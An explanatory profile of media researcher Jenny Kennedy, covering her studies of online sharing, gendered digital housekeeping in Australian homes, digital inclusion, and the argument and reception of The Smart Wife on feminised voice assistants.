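# Jenny Kennedy: career and research on digital media, the home and digital inclusion

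## Who is Jenny Kennedy, and how did a doctorate on sharing lead to RMIT?

Jenny Kennedy is an Associate Professor in Media and Communication at RMIT University in Melbourne, Australia, who studies how people live with digital technology at home. Much of Kennedy's current work concerns digital inclusion, meaning people's ability to access, afford and effectively use the internet and digital technology. Kennedy's profile at ADM+S, a research centre where Kennedy is an Associate Investigator, mentions low-income families, women in rural areas and remote Indigenous communities.

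Kennedy began her career by asking why social media companies like the word "sharing" so much, and what people are actually doing when they share something online.

### From Swinburne to RMIT

Kennedy took a doctorate at Swinburne University of Technology, also in Melbourne, based at its Institute for Social Research. The thesis, *Sharing in networked culture: Imagination, labour and desire*, draws on interviews from 2011 and 2012. Its year is unclear. John and Sützl, academics who also write about sharing, cite it as 2014, while other citations give 2015.

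Kennedy then became a research fellow at the University of Melbourne and, during the fellowship, published "Conceptual boundaries of sharing", an article from the same line of research. Its contributor's note mentions a recently completed PhD.

Kennedy had probably moved to RMIT as a postdoctoral research fellow by 2017. TelSoc's *Jenny Kennedy*, an author page from an Australian telecommunications association, lists the RMIT post alongside a May 2017 article on household bandwidth. The page also lists interests in social media, everyday technology, ebook lending and the domain names industry. The ebook work was about public libraries. A report listed on APO's *Jenny Kennedy*, a page in an online collection of policy research, presents a national survey of how Australian libraries decide which ebooks to buy and how they weigh their collection goals against their constraints.

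By 2018 the home had become central to Kennedy's research. Kennedy's chapter "Oversharing Is the Norm" appeared that year in the edited collection *Digital Intimate Publics and Social Media* (Dobson, Robards and Carah, 2018). The collection's biographical note describes Kennedy as researching the social consequences of digital media "in domestic contexts", with three books on the way. One was about sharing. Kennedy was writing the other two with co-authors, one on digital media in the home and one on consumer markets and home-making.

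From 2020 to 2023 Kennedy held a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), a competitive fellowship from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that funds much of the country's university research. Liquid Architecture's *Jenny Kennedy*, a biography for an arts event in October 2020, describes two strands of research, one on the digital inclusion of people on low incomes and the other on the gendering of AI and automation in the home. It gives Kennedy's job title as still postdoctoral fellow. MPavilion's *Jenny Kennedy*, a biography from 2022, gives the title as "Research Fellow", so the associate professorship dates from 2022 at the earliest.

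RMIT University's staff page, *Jenny Kennedy*, still lists the sharing economy first among Kennedy's teaching interests. The student projects under Kennedy's supervision include one on online food delivery in Surabaya and Melbourne and another on mothers who run businesses through Chinese social commerce. The most recent, from March 2026, is an ethnographic project on designing digital inclusion programs.

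### What platforms mean by "sharing"

In October 2006 Chris Hughes, who was managing Facebook's new share feature, announced on the company's blog that share links had appeared across the web, on news articles and videos. In another post that month, titled "Sharing is Daring", a pun on "sharing is caring", he urged readers to "go forth and share" out of respect for the world's kindergarten teachers.

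Kennedy opens the first chapter of *Digital Media, Sharing and Everyday Life* (2020), the book that grew out of this research, with these posts. The joke works because most people learned as small children that sharing is good. Hughes was asking them to feel the same way about a button that sends a link to a list of contacts. Four years later Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that when people share more, "the world becomes more open and connected", and in 2011 Twitter's blog carried a similar message about bringing the world closer.

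In "Conceptual boundaries of sharing", Kennedy turns this observation into a general claim. She argues that social media platforms try to cultivate an "imaginary" of sharing, a common picture of what sharing is and why people do it, by taking over the word's good associations with community, generosity, cooperation and participation. Platforms have a commercial reason to call this activity "sharing", which sounds much friendlier than "supplying data". The more contacts people have and the more they post, the more data a platform collects, and a company can profit from holding that data without selling it.

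Company blog posts are good evidence of how companies wanted people to think about sharing, but Kennedy's interviews are better evidence of what users thought. One interviewee, under the pseudonym Esel, worried about pressing "like" on a brand's page because Facebook would pass the "like" on to friends, who would conclude that Esel loved the brand when Esel only quite liked it. Companies described the click as easy, but it took a fair amount of thought about who would see it and what they would make of it. Kennedy calls this effort labour, a word that appears in the thesis's subtitle.

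Kennedy also argues in the article that other scholars had made sharing a central concept of networked culture without working out how it differs from other kinds of exchange or examining the concept critically enough. Kennedy finds three perspectives in their writing, which treat sharing as an economy driven by social capital, as scaled distribution, and as a site of social intensification. Kennedy's history of the early internet, in *Digital Media, Sharing and Everyday Life*, includes an episode that fits each perspective. The episodes take place on ARPANET, the network of mostly university computers that the US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) launched in 1969.

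Social capital is the advantage a person draws from relationships and reputation. Someone who answers a stranger's plumbing question in a neighbourhood group isn't paid, but gains a reputation for being helpful, which may help them later. In the early 1970s, ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, was an early enthusiast for email. Programme managers at headquarters came to believe that emailing him would bring them closer to him and help with their budgets, so they started using email too.

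Scaled distribution is sharing that reaches many people. A cook who sends a recipe to forty relatives in a group chat still has the recipe, and now they have it too. Les Earnest, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the first spelling checker around 1966, but nobody else adopted it. An improved version from around 1971 spread across the world over ARPANET because researchers left their files unprotected and copied freely from one another, a practice Earnest called "benign theft".

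In social intensification, the contact matters more than the thing shared. A parent who sends a grandparent a photo of a child's lost tooth is mainly keeping in touch. On ARPANET, mailing lists on topics such as science fiction gave people who lived far apart a sense of belonging to a group. The network's builders had expected people to use it mainly to log in to distant computers and transfer files, but by 1973 email made up three-quarters of the traffic.

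Many acts fit more than one of these descriptions. The recipe can spread widely, bring a family closer and make the cook look good, all at once. That overlap is a large part of why Kennedy thinks the term is "fraught with ambiguity". The ambiguity helps platforms because a company can point to the warmth of sharing with a grandparent while building a tool for wide distribution.

ARPA used its power over universities to promote sharing, for its own reasons, more than thirty years before the share button. This also complicates the story that Facebook spoiled an innocent idea. Lawrence Roberts, who managed the ARPANET programme, recalled that most universities didn't want outsiders using their computers. Each preferred to have its own machine and "hide in the corner", but ARPA was paying for their research and forced them to join. They came round to the network a couple of years later, once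 they found they could share research and write papers together. This history fits Kennedy's view that sharing was a social norm before social media existed. The platforms inherited the norm and used it commercially.

### From a word to a set of practices

The article ends by proposing that researchers look at sharing practices, which Kennedy attempts to do in *Digital Media, Sharing and Everyday Life*. Routledge released the book in October 2019 with a copyright date of 2020, so both years appear in lists of Kennedy's work.

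Its method is practice theory, which studies what people routinely do, and the things and meanings involved, rather than what individuals think or choose. Zhongqing He's (2020) review, *Jenny Kennedy, Digital Media, Sharing and Everyday Life*, gives the most detailed account of how Kennedy uses it. Kennedy treats a sharing practice as a combination of symbolic values, materials and competencies. When someone shares a holiday photo, the values might include the idea that friends like to hear from each other. The materials are the phone, the app and the network. The competence is knowing how to post the photo and who will see it, including the boss.

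Practice theory suits the problem because it lets Kennedy study the routine itself and allow for the influence of both platforms and users, without deciding in advance which controls behaviour. Esel had second thoughts about pressing "like", which suggests that platforms don't simply shape what people do. But so many people feel they ought to post that it's hard to see users as simply choosing freely. A close description of routines can't easily show how common they are, though, or how much of any one routine is due to the platform's design.

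The second half of the book applies this to what participants told Kennedy about their everyday use of devices and social media. It has three chapters, on disclosure, reciprocity and technology.

Disclosure involves deciding what to tell others and what to keep back. Online, the boundary between the two keeps moving, which Kennedy partly attributes to context collapse. This happens when audiences who would normally be apart, such as relatives, colleagues and old school friends, all see the same post, so a joke meant for one group reaches the others. People learn what is acceptable partly by watching others and partly by getting it wrong. They keep negotiating the boundary because they also want the connection that comes from telling people things.

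In 2013, Kennedy and Esther Milne argued that sharing is impossible without reciprocity. According to He's review of the book, people meet this expectation by trying to match what others share, thinking ahead about the consequences of a post, and listening. Listening leaves little or no trace on the screen, but someone who reads a friend's posts every day and never comments may still be reciprocating. Anticipating how people will react to a post and interpreting other people's posts also take work, some of it emotional.

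The last chapter, "Intimate technologies", deals with what the equipment makes easy or hard. Kennedy looks at interfaces, devices and whole networks of users in turn. A share button beside every article encourages different behaviour from a phone that is always within reach. But people interpret these possibilities differently, depending on the situation and their past experience.

Zhongqing He, of the University of Science and Technology Beijing, reviewed the book very favourably, praising its descriptions of how people share, its demonstration of practice theory on real data and its accessible style, and writing that its importance "cannot be overstated". The reviewer's one complaint is that the book ends rather abruptly, without a conclusion to draw the findings together. Kennedy may have planned one. A pre-publication British Library catalogue record for *Digital media, sharing, and everyday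 life* (2018) lists a final chapter called "Conclusion" that is missing from the published contents.

The complaint matters because Kennedy began by objecting that nobody had properly separated sharing from gift-giving and other forms of exchange. A concluding chapter was the natural place to say where the boundary lies after all the interviews, and without one readers have to piece the answer together from the chapters on disclosure, reciprocity and technology. The review by He is mostly summary and doesn't develop this criticism. Nor does it discuss how closely the participants' habits resemble other people's, which is a fair question for any qualitative study.

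### Research groups and collaborators

At RMIT, Kennedy has belonged to the Technology, Communication and Policy Lab and been a core member of the Digital Ethnography Research Centre (DERC). Ethnographers observe and interview people where they live or work. This approach suits practice theory, because people often describe their own routines poorly and a visitor can watch what they do. For example, a researcher studying how a family shares one laptop can learn a lot from seeing where they keep it.

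Kennedy's other affiliation is with the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which is based at RMIT. Automated decision-making covers systems that make or shape decisions with little or no human involvement. According to *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*, a page from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), another member, the centre began in 2020, is funded until 2027 and has research groups, or "nodes", at eight Australian universities. It brings together media researchers, other social scientists, lawyers, computer scientists and data scientists, and its stated aim is automated decision-making that is "responsible, ethical and inclusive". Researchers at the UNSW node work on trust in an age of synthetic media, automated systems that affect animals and ecosystems, and sensors and surveillance in shared spaces.

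Kennedy was an Associate Investigator in ADM+S by October 2020, the centre's first year, and still holds that role at the RMIT node. Chief Investigators carry the main responsibility for a centre's research and often run parts of it. Deborah Lupton, for example, leads the UNSW node and the centre's work on health, and co-leads its programme on people. An Associate Investigator generally contributes research without that responsibility, so it would be wrong to credit Kennedy with all of the centre's output or to treat ADM+S positions as Kennedy's own.

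Most of Kennedy's research since the doctorate has been collaborative. Kennedy wrote *The Smart Wife* (2020), a feminist critique of voice assistants and other smart home devices, with Yolande Strengers, who studies technology and energy use in the home. Kennedy also worked on *Digital Domesticity* (2020) with household-media researchers whose group has roots at the University of Melbourne. Rankless, a publications database, lists two of them, Bjørn Nansen and Rowan Wilken, among Kennedy's co-authors. It also lists Julian Thomas, who leads the team behind the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which uses surveys to score how well people in Australia can access, afford and use the internet.

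## What did the studies inside Australian homes find?

In the household studies, Kennedy and several co-authors examined the work of getting a home online and keeping it connected, and who does that work. Kennedy's earlier research on sharing dealt with what people do once they are online.

### Twenty-two homes on a new network

In 2009 the Australian government decided to build the National Broadband Network (NBN), a A$44 billion project to connect 93% of premises by fibre-optic cable and the rest by wireless and satellite. Wilken, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming the tyranny of distance*, call it the largest infrastructure project in the country's history. In 2013 a slower mix of fibre, older cables and wireless replaced the original design.

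That year and the next, Kennedy, Michael Arnold, Martin Gibbs, Bjørn Nansen and Rowan Wilken studied 22 households in Victoria that already had an NBN connection. The ARC funded the work. City and suburban homes had fibre to the door, regional homes used wireless and remote ones used satellite. The households' technology ranged from a few simple devices to set-ups the researchers call "bleeding edge". The team interviewed the people in each home and had them give a tour of their technology.

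In *Digital housekeepers and domestic expertise in the networked home* (2015), Kennedy, Nansen and colleagues use these visits to study "digital housekeeping". The term comes from *Making the Home Network at Home* (2007), where Tolmie, Crabtree and colleagues used it for the work of setting up and maintaining a home network. Tolmie and colleagues chose to leave gender aside and concentrate on the tasks. Kennedy and her colleagues included gender in their analysis, partly because housekeeping has a long history as women's unpaid work.

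Some of the tasks involve films, music and other files. With faster broadband, the chore moved from getting files to storing them. Doug, who lived with his young family about four hours east of Melbourne, had a satellite connection. For the family's Saturday film night he had to find something suitable and start the download early, because an interruption could mean a wait of several hours. Three young professionals in inner Melbourne had fibre and didn't have this problem, but their two full hard drives were so untidy that they kept downloading things they already had, until one of them, Christine, reorganised the files.

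People also worked on the equipment itself, hiding wires, stacking drives neatly and spending hours checking whether a new device would work with the old ones. Diane and Scott had to investigate why their wireless doorbell rang whenever someone turned on the living-room lights by remote control.

### Who becomes the household expert

Kennedy and colleagues looked for three signs of expertise: understanding how a system works, being able to pass that knowledge on, and having done a task so often that it has become automatic. Diane showed some understanding but little ability to pass it on. She had just worked out two ways to set up email on a phone, a task that a brother who worked in IT had failed to do, but when Scott asked her a question, she couldn't explain the answer.

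Counting adults and teenagers, 17 of the 29 male participants qualified as experts, compared with 6 of the 28 female participants. The count partly reflects reputation, because it relies on how people described themselves and each other. During one visit, Amy talked readily about her own use of technology but left nearly everything else, including the tour, to her husband Jeremy, although the researchers kept trying to draw her in. Visits may therefore understate how much people like Amy know.

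Kennedy and the other researchers explain the pattern as a cycle, borrowing from research on ordinary chores. Whoever is first bothered by a pile of washing does the laundry, gets good at it, and soon everyone thinks of laundry as that person's job. Riley, an accountant, spent many hours choosing a server for the home he shared with Ashley, who said, "I just want things to work." As Riley learned more with each purchase, Ashley had less reason to learn. Women could be the experts too. Adele never learned to download films because Tom and Emily, the household's "download queen", did it for her.

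The expert's interests can also create work. Jeremy taught network design at a university and ran a server at home, partly to show to students. He spent about a night a week maintaining it and sometimes told the family that they would have no internet or television recordings for an hour. In another home, Nicholas had installed a Mesh Potato, a cheap open-source device for making internet calls on an old telephone. It often crashed, so Marwa called her parents on a mobile or Skype.

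Some of the men's work on technology kept the household running, but some was a hobby that occasionally disrupted it, so they had not simply taken on a new share of the housework. Participants tended to describe all of it as a choice. The researchers argue that this description hides how much the household depends on the work and makes it awkward to complain about how the work is divided. They also speculate that time spent on technology may push other chores onto other people. Their caution seems right, because interviews and tours don't measure how many hours anyone spends on chores.

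Rode and Shenan Poole (2018), in *Putting the gender back in digital housekeeping*, challenge the idea that technical expertise explains the division of labour. They argue that people's efforts to express a gender identity determine whether and how they engage with technology at home. In the Victorian households the two explanations are hard to separate, because people became skilled at what interested them and the skill became part of their identity. But people could also learn quickly when they had a practical reason. Donald had never owned a computer, and about seven months later he was running his business's website, using software for the parts he didn't understand.

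### The home in a larger system

The same five researchers combined this fieldwork with older studies in *Digital Domesticity* (Oxford University Press, 2020). They argue that a home's people and devices form an ecology, whose parts depend on one another, and that this ecology affects and responds to much larger social and technical networks. On this view, nobody can understand the home while ignoring those networks. Doug's film night, for example, depended on a family routine and his planning, but also on a national decision about who would get fibre and who would get satellite.

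The book follows technologies through their whole life in the home. People adopt them and adapt to them, use and maintain some, neglect others, and eventually have to deal with those that fail or become obsolete. The book takes a wider view than most earlier research on home technology, which tended to follow a single device, such as the computer or the mobile phone, often from the moment of purchase.

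The research draws on two decades of fieldwork, according to the University of Melbourne's project page, *Digital domesticity*, starting when a typical home had a landline, a shared television and one computer on a dial-up connection. The methods included interviews, technology tours and data that participants sent in through mobile apps. Kennedy joined partway through. The project's publications go back to 2003, but the first with Kennedy's name is from 2013, so the earlier fieldwork is better credited to the other researchers.

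### Thirty-one smart homes and Intel's three concepts

By the late 2010s, companies were selling connected lights, locks, cameras and voice assistants for the home, but sales were slower than they had hoped, particularly among women. Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home*, studied 31 Australian households that had adopted the technology early. Yolande Strengers of Monash University led the project, working with Kennedy, Paula Arcari and Larissa Nicholls of RMIT and Melissa Gregg of the chipmaker Intel.

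Intel made a gift towards the research and employed one of the authors, and the three concepts in the title came from its plan for "ambient computing" in the home. Intel had already used some of the academics' earlier research in that plan. The team coded what participants told them under the three concepts, with a separate category for anything that didn't fit. This was a reasonable way to find out what each concept meant to people living with the devices, but a weaker test of whether these were the right three concepts, since householders hadn't come up with them and rarely used the word "protection".

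Strengers and a co-author other than Kennedy visited each home for between one and two and a half hours. Where possible, they interviewed all the adults together, toured the technology and took photographs. The 42 participants were 25 men and 17 women, and the researchers deliberately recruited three women who had set up their own systems. Of the 24 households that gave an income, 12 earned more than A$156,000 a year and another nine earned at least A$104,100. Most households included someone, usually a man, who worked in technology or engineering.

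**Protection** meant looking after people and animals as well as keeping burglars out. David secretly watched his children through cameras to see whether they were doing their homework. He also checked on his dogs, for whom he had put a television in the laundry, and once came home because a toy had jammed the dog door. Kirra used a shower that her children, who had special needs, couldn't turn on by themselves. The researchers interpreted David's monitoring as a way for men to express care through technology, but this is generous given that he filmed his children in secret. Other participants saw dangers in the technology. Floyd, an IT expert, pointed out that someone could use a smart lock to shut another person out of the house.

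**Productivity** mostly meant small conveniences, such as switching off a light by voice when both hands were full, or saving energy. The benefits were much larger for Rachel, who had a debilitating disability. She could see who was at the front door and let them in without using energy she needed for other things. She hoped more of this technology would let disabled people live at home with fewer visits from carers.

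The main source of **pleasure** was lighting. Kristi and Bill's friends liked to stay at what the couple called their "resort", and Ken and April danced to music from Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, while making breakfast. Many men also enjoyed tinkering. Gabriel spent up to 12 hours a week on what he called a hobby, although he admitted the software was "ridiculously difficult" for people without an IT background.

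### Angela and the time she saved

Angela, a chief executive and single mother of two young sons, used a Google Home voice assistant for her calendar, shopping lists and timers, which helped her fit parenting and housework around the business. Her smart lock sent access codes to the people who rented her house over the summer. Unlike most of the women in the study, she did her own digital housekeeping.

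One of the two things that bothered Angela was that her assistants had female voices. Kennedy explains in *Future tech lacks female smarts*, a 2019 Monash University news item, that Angela was "disturbed" by this as a feminist and changed the voices to a man's. She didn't want her sons to learn that cleaning and administrative jobs belong to women. Kennedy and Strengers developed this concern into the argument of *The Smart Wife* the following year.

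Angela's other doubt was about what happened to the time she saved. She said household appliances had "just crammed more into our lives", and she expected automation to do the same by giving women more time to go to work. Strengers and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's "time bind", in which women are expected to run a household and do a full paid job as well. Unlike the devices' voices, these expectations couldn't be changed in the settings. Angela liked the devices and was good at using them, so her doubts can't be put down to unfamiliarity.

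### Men, women and the limits of the sample

Men and women in the study often wanted different things from the technology. Men did most of the installing, fixing and energy monitoring, and were more willing to keep trying when something broke. Most women wanted the technology to "just work". They were more enthusiastic about lighting, relaxing spaces and entertaining guests, and they valued devices that let them do several jobs at once. Some women felt shut out of learning more because men dominated the online support forums and filled them with technical detail. The researchers want designers to make products that need less maintenance and work for everyone in the house, and don't conclude that women should catch up with men.

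They also warn that a home in which one person controls the locks and cameras could make domestic abuse easier. They say they based this warning on what they saw about who controls the technology and on other people's research on abuse survivors, not on abuse they found in the 31 households. Interviewing couples together is a good way to see how they divide the work, but it is unlikely to reveal whether one of them feels watched.

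Strengers and colleagues won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2019, a leading conference on how people use computers, but the researchers say their findings can't be generalised. A study of thirty-one homes can show that an arrangement exists and how the people in it understand it, but not what share of Australian homes work this way. Early adopters are also likely to be richer and keener on tinkering than later buyers. Almost all the couples were heterosexual, so the study tells us little about how same-sex couples divide the work.

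The 2015 study gives the gender finding some support, because its households ranged from novices to enthusiasts and men still did more of the digital housekeeping. The two projects aren't fully independent, since Kennedy worked on both. In a later study of smart homes, Aagaard (2022) similarly found that digital housekeeping could change who does what, but could also become a new means of control and reinforce existing gender roles. This evidence is too old to settle whether the pattern held in 2025 or 2026. Newer devices may need less setting up, which would reduce the work but not necessarily change who does it.

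### The fellowship on digital exclusion

Angela was a single parent with plenty of technology. Kennedy's DECRA project appears to have been about single parents who struggle to pay for a decent internet connection. ADM+S gives the fellowship's dates but not its title. The grant is almost certainly *The lived experience of digital exclusion*, listed in a 2021 public record from the Australian Research Council as a DECRA worth A$469,758 that ran at RMIT from November 2020 to October 2023. The record names only the university, so the link to Kennedy is an inference from the scheme, the place and the dates.

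The project started from the problem that single parents on low incomes need the internet for health services, education and work but struggle to afford a good connection. It was planned as the first detailed qualitative study of this group, looking at how they negotiate, save and find workarounds to stay online. The results were meant to inform government policy and to get researchers to give more weight to the cost of taking part when they think about digital inclusion.

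The record lists aims but no results or publications. The 2019 smart home paper acknowledges a DECRA, but its number belongs to the 2015 round, five years before Kennedy's. RMIT researchers evaluated Connected Students, a program in Shepparton, Victoria, in which the telecommunications company Telstra gave low-income families a laptop and unlimited broadband. It overlapped with the fellowship in time and subject, but the Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Telstra Connected Students Report* (2022) lists only 13 one-parent families among 63 households, so its findings can't substitute for those of the single-parent study.

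## What does The Smart Wife argue, and how well does the argument hold?

Angela solved the problem for one household by switching her voice assistants to a man's voice. In *The Smart Wife*, Strengers and Kennedy (2020) ask why companies made so many household devices behave like obliging women, and whether this affects how people treat real women. They use "smart wives" to mean feminised AI, robots and appliances that take on the traditional work of a wife.

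### How the book came about

Yolande Strengers, a digital sociologist, worked in communications for the energy and sustainability sectors before becoming an academic, according to DIF's award profile *Why Smart Home Devices Need a Feminist Reboot* (2022).

Strengers became interested in feminised devices while interviewing people about the usefulness and environmental impact of connected devices, as she explained in Monash Lens' *Help or hindrance?* (2020). Sometimes the voice assistant in the room answered her question, and the householders would apologise for "her" being glitchy or not very smart. It fascinated Strengers that they blamed the female persona, even as a joke, when the fault lay with its designers.

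Kennedy had found in other homes that men usually set up the networked devices. Monash Lens calls these separate research projects, but Kennedy also co-wrote the paper on the 31 smart homes. Kennedy and Strengers have also promoted the book together, including in a talk at Google that Nickels (2021) reported for ADM+S in *Why smart home devices need a feminist reboot*. They present the argument as shared, so crediting either of them with a particular chapter makes little sense. Strengers has since won an A$1 million ARC fellowship to study home helper robots, which, according to Monash University's *Globally-renowned digital sociologist receives $1M Future Fellowship*, builds on the book.

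### From a "wife drought" to a smart wife

Strengers and Kennedy argue that societies face a "wife drought" as more women take paid jobs and fewer people marry. The work still has to be done, and women do about 75% of the world's unpaid care and domestic labour. Companies now sell devices that do, or promise to do, some of this "wifework". Wifework includes vacuuming, keeping the shopping list, reminding someone to pick up the dry-cleaning, keeping people company and, in the case of sex robots, providing sex. Kennedy defines a smart wife as any technology "designed to perform any kind of wifely role in the home" in *It's time to give Siri, Alexa, and other smart home devices*, a Digital Trends interview with both researchers. This definition includes devices that don't speak, such as robot vacuums.

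Strengers and Kennedy argue that the main model for these devices is the white, middle-class American housewife of the 1950s, often by way of science fiction. Other countries have their own versions. *Male-Order Brides*, an excerpt adapted for Slate, describes Azuma Hikari, a Japanese hologram assistant inside a glass tube about 30 centimetres high. Her makers call her a "bride character". She is a giggling 20-year-old in a short skirt who turns off the lights when her "master" leaves, messages him to come home early and remembers their anniversary.

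Strengers and Kennedy next argue that smart devices sold all over the world carry the ideas about homes and wives of the fairly narrow group that designs them, though they don't think every man who designs one is a misogynist. When the book came out, men held between 77% and 83% of technical jobs at Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and General Electric, and made up 90% of Google's AI research staff. Women's share of American computer science degrees had fallen from 37% in the early 1980s to 18% in 2016.

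This is one of the weaker steps in the argument, because we can't tell from staff numbers why a company picked a particular voice. In *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, Blakemore (2024) gives the simpler explanation that most people prefer them. Strengers and Kennedy accept that this preference exists, but they think it comes partly from the stereotype. People like a female voice for help with housework or talk about relationships, but distrust one for driving directions.

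The last step of Strengers and Kennedy's argument is that feminised devices can do harm, because the way people treat them is "reflected back in how we treat people in general", and women in particular. Owners swear at their assistants and call a device ditzy when it fails, which repeats an old insult about women's intelligence. American fighter pilots nicknamed a female-voiced warning system "Bitchin' Betty" because it got louder and sterner when they ignored it.

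### Rosie and the robot vacuum

Four chapters of the book are named after smart wives. The first is Rosie, the robot maid in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*, who cleans, cooks and plays basketball with the family's son. Rosie inspired the Roomba robot vacuum, and many owners name their vacuum after her.

A Roomba leaves its owner with a lot more to do than Rosie left the Jetsons. The owner has to clear the floor before it runs, worry about it hitting the dog's mess, untangle it when it gets caught, and reconnect it to the wi-fi when it drops off. This is more digital housekeeping, which Kennedy says people don't count as housework.

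Strengers and Kennedy link this to the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's argument that household technology often makes "more work for mother". In a talk for the Institute for Gender and the Economy at the University of Toronto's business school, Kennedy added that people who own a smart wife are then expected to be better organised and get more done in a day, much as Angela had said about appliances.

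They also object to the fantasy itself, because it implies that if a machine can do housework silently in the background, the work must be "mundane, easy, and valueless". Yet the home robots of 2020 couldn't fold a fitted sheet or change a nappy, which is a good sign that the work isn't easy. The Rosie chapter is persuasive because the extra chores and the low opinion of housework are easy to observe, and it needs no theory about how talking to a robot changes anyone's character.

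### Pepper, Alexa and Harmony

Pepper is a humanoid robot of ambiguous gender. Engineers often make such robots cute or childlike because people find very human-looking ones frightening. Care robots may benefit women most, since women live longer than men and are more likely to develop dementia. But Strengers and Kennedy also cite the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who suggests that there is a push in Japan to use care robots to give women more time to have children. The robots could therefore relieve women of the traditional duty of caregiving but help push them towards motherhood.

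The chapter on Alexa turns to ecofeminism, which links the exploitation of women with the exploitation of the environment. Here Strengers and Kennedy criticise their own project, because a better smart wife for every home would still mean more devices, more energy use and more sales for Amazon. Their answer, as Paxling, a reviewer from Lund University, reports it, is more a hope than a plan. They say people can change the smart wife from within the market while using ecofeminist ideas to challenge the market itself.

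Harmony, an American sex robot, has 18 personality traits for its owner to choose from, including "jealous" and "shy", and remembers the owner's favourite food. Strengers and Kennedy object to the pornographic idea of women behind the robot, which in some cases celebrates sex without consent, but say they aren't there to "vilify anyone's kinks". They see possible benefits if designers build in affirmative consent, where a partner has to actively agree. Kennedy also co-wrote an ADM+S report on a Public Interest Sex Tech Hackathon, which looked for ethical ways to govern the data that such technologies collect about sexual pleasure, health and wellbeing.

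### What the book uses as evidence

A four-page note on methodology follows the last chapter. Paxling lists the book's sources as interviews, observation and home tours in Australian households, interviews with people in the Australian industry, and an analysis of media articles, trade articles and promotional videos from several countries. Strengers and Kennedy also draw on films, television and other people's research on robots and computers.

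This material is good evidence of how companies imagine and advertise a device. A promotional video in which Hikari waits for her master to come home directly shows what her makers were selling. The household visits also show who installs the devices and how people talk about them. But nobody measured the householders' attitudes to women before and after they bought an assistant, so this research can't establish the last step of the argument.

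### The reboot

The book ends with a nine-part "manifesta" for redesigning the smart wife. Strengers and Kennedy think Angela's solution, a male voice, is not enough, because a male butler with the same servile personality would leave most of the problem in place. They want designers to "queer" the smart wife, which means moving away from a fixed choice between a standard woman and a standard man.

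One existing model is KAI, a chatbot that steers people away from sexual suggestions and questions about its gender. The writer Jacqueline Feldman designed its personality. Strengers would like more people from fields such as anthropology and sociology to do this kind of work. Kennedy particularly emphasises "who gets to code", and expects that having more women in the industry would change which users designers have in mind. The manifesta also calls for ethical guidelines and affirmative consent.

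Most of these demands are directed at companies. Strengers and Kennedy think it is unrealistic to ask people to "divorce" the smart wife, since assistants are already in their phones, televisions and speakers, and many people find them useful. They would rather pressure technology companies and those who can regulate them.

They also write in Slate that they "aren't man or tech haters". In BroadAgenda's *Alexa and Siri?* (2020), Strengers says they don't think all digital or robot helpers are "terrible and a waste of time". She says some are useful and innovative, but that these helpers can't fully replace the emotional and social care a person gives.

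### What reviewers objected to

Reviewing *The Smart Wife* for Times Higher Education, Rottenberg (2020) calls the critique "trenchant – if somewhat predictable". It's hardly surprising that companies building machines to do housework make them feminine. Rottenberg still finds the analysis important because it exposes how new technology continues the old habit of undervaluing domestic work and care. Rottenberg also notes that Strengers and Kennedy chose to reboot the smart wife rather than call for its elimination or for the abolition of exploitative capitalism. Rottenberg treats this as pragmatism, and their remarks about "divorce" support that reading.

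Paxling enjoyed the book but wants readers to stop treating smart wives as "technofixes" for the division of housework and start caring for them as "beloved, relational artefacts". Strengers would agree about technofixes, as she has said that a smart device can't solve every problem. Caring for the devices is harder to reconcile with the book. Strengers told Digital Trends that she worries about the trend of making robots likable, because big eyes and soothing voices help companies get their products accepted and reinforce expectations of how women should look and behave. Experiments by Ashley Martin and Malia Mason, reported in *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (Staloch, 2022), give some support to this worry. They found that giving a technology a gender increased people's affection for it and also reinforced stereotypes.

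The historian of technology Rachel Maines wrote the most critical of the three reviews, published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2023). She calls the concern that people will treat women as they treat their devices "conceptually exaggerated" and the Alexa chapter "almost entirely speculative". People swore at household equipment long before it could respond to speech. Maines's father-in-law, a millwright, was certain that machinery worked better when he swore at it. Maines also asks why the book makes no comparison with industrial robots, and whether people who curse a car-making robot are likely to abuse car workers.

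Kennedy had already answered part of this in the Digital Trends interview. She said the concern is "not about protecting robot feelings", and she didn't claim that a man who mistreats a sex robot will do the same to a woman. "But still, it just feeds the culture," she said. This claim is more modest but harder to test, because almost any change in a culture has many causes.

There is some evidence that people treat talking machines differently from a millwright's machines. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, describe an older study by Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam of conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky. Users' insults and sexual comments were unlike curses at a faulty tool, and were more frequent and aggressive than those in conversations between people. But the users seemed to know that their words were harmless. The study partly answers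 Maines, but it does not show that anyone carried the behaviour into real life.

Maines also accepts that smart homes create risks such as stalking, hacking and identity theft, but can't see how a feminist reboot would reduce them. This criticism is fair, because hackers can break into a badly secured microphone whatever personality the assistant has.

### Do feminised assistants change how people treat women?

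The claim that feminised assistants reinforce stereotypes holds only if people treat feminised machines differently from other machines, and if this affects how they think about or behave towards women.

The evidence for the first is fairly good. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers labelled the partners as humans or bots and gave them different genders. They also asked players to predict what their partner would do, to distinguish those who betrayed out of distrust from those who expected cooperation and took advantage of it.

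In an experiment that Bazazi and colleagues published in *iScience* in December 2025, players cooperated more with female bots (55%) than with male ones (40%), which doesn't look like contempt. But 49% of betrayals of female partners, human or bot, were attempts to take advantage of expected cooperation, compared with 18% for male partners. That is about 20% of all choices with female partners and 11% with male ones. This motive was most common against female bots. The experiment used written labels, so it didn't test the effect of a voice.

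In Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, the legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of interactions with a female-bodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male one and 2% for a robot without a gender. It is unclear how common this is at home. Lima and Morisseau point out that Apple, Amazon and Google don't release people's conversations with their assistants, and that some of the insults may be jokes.

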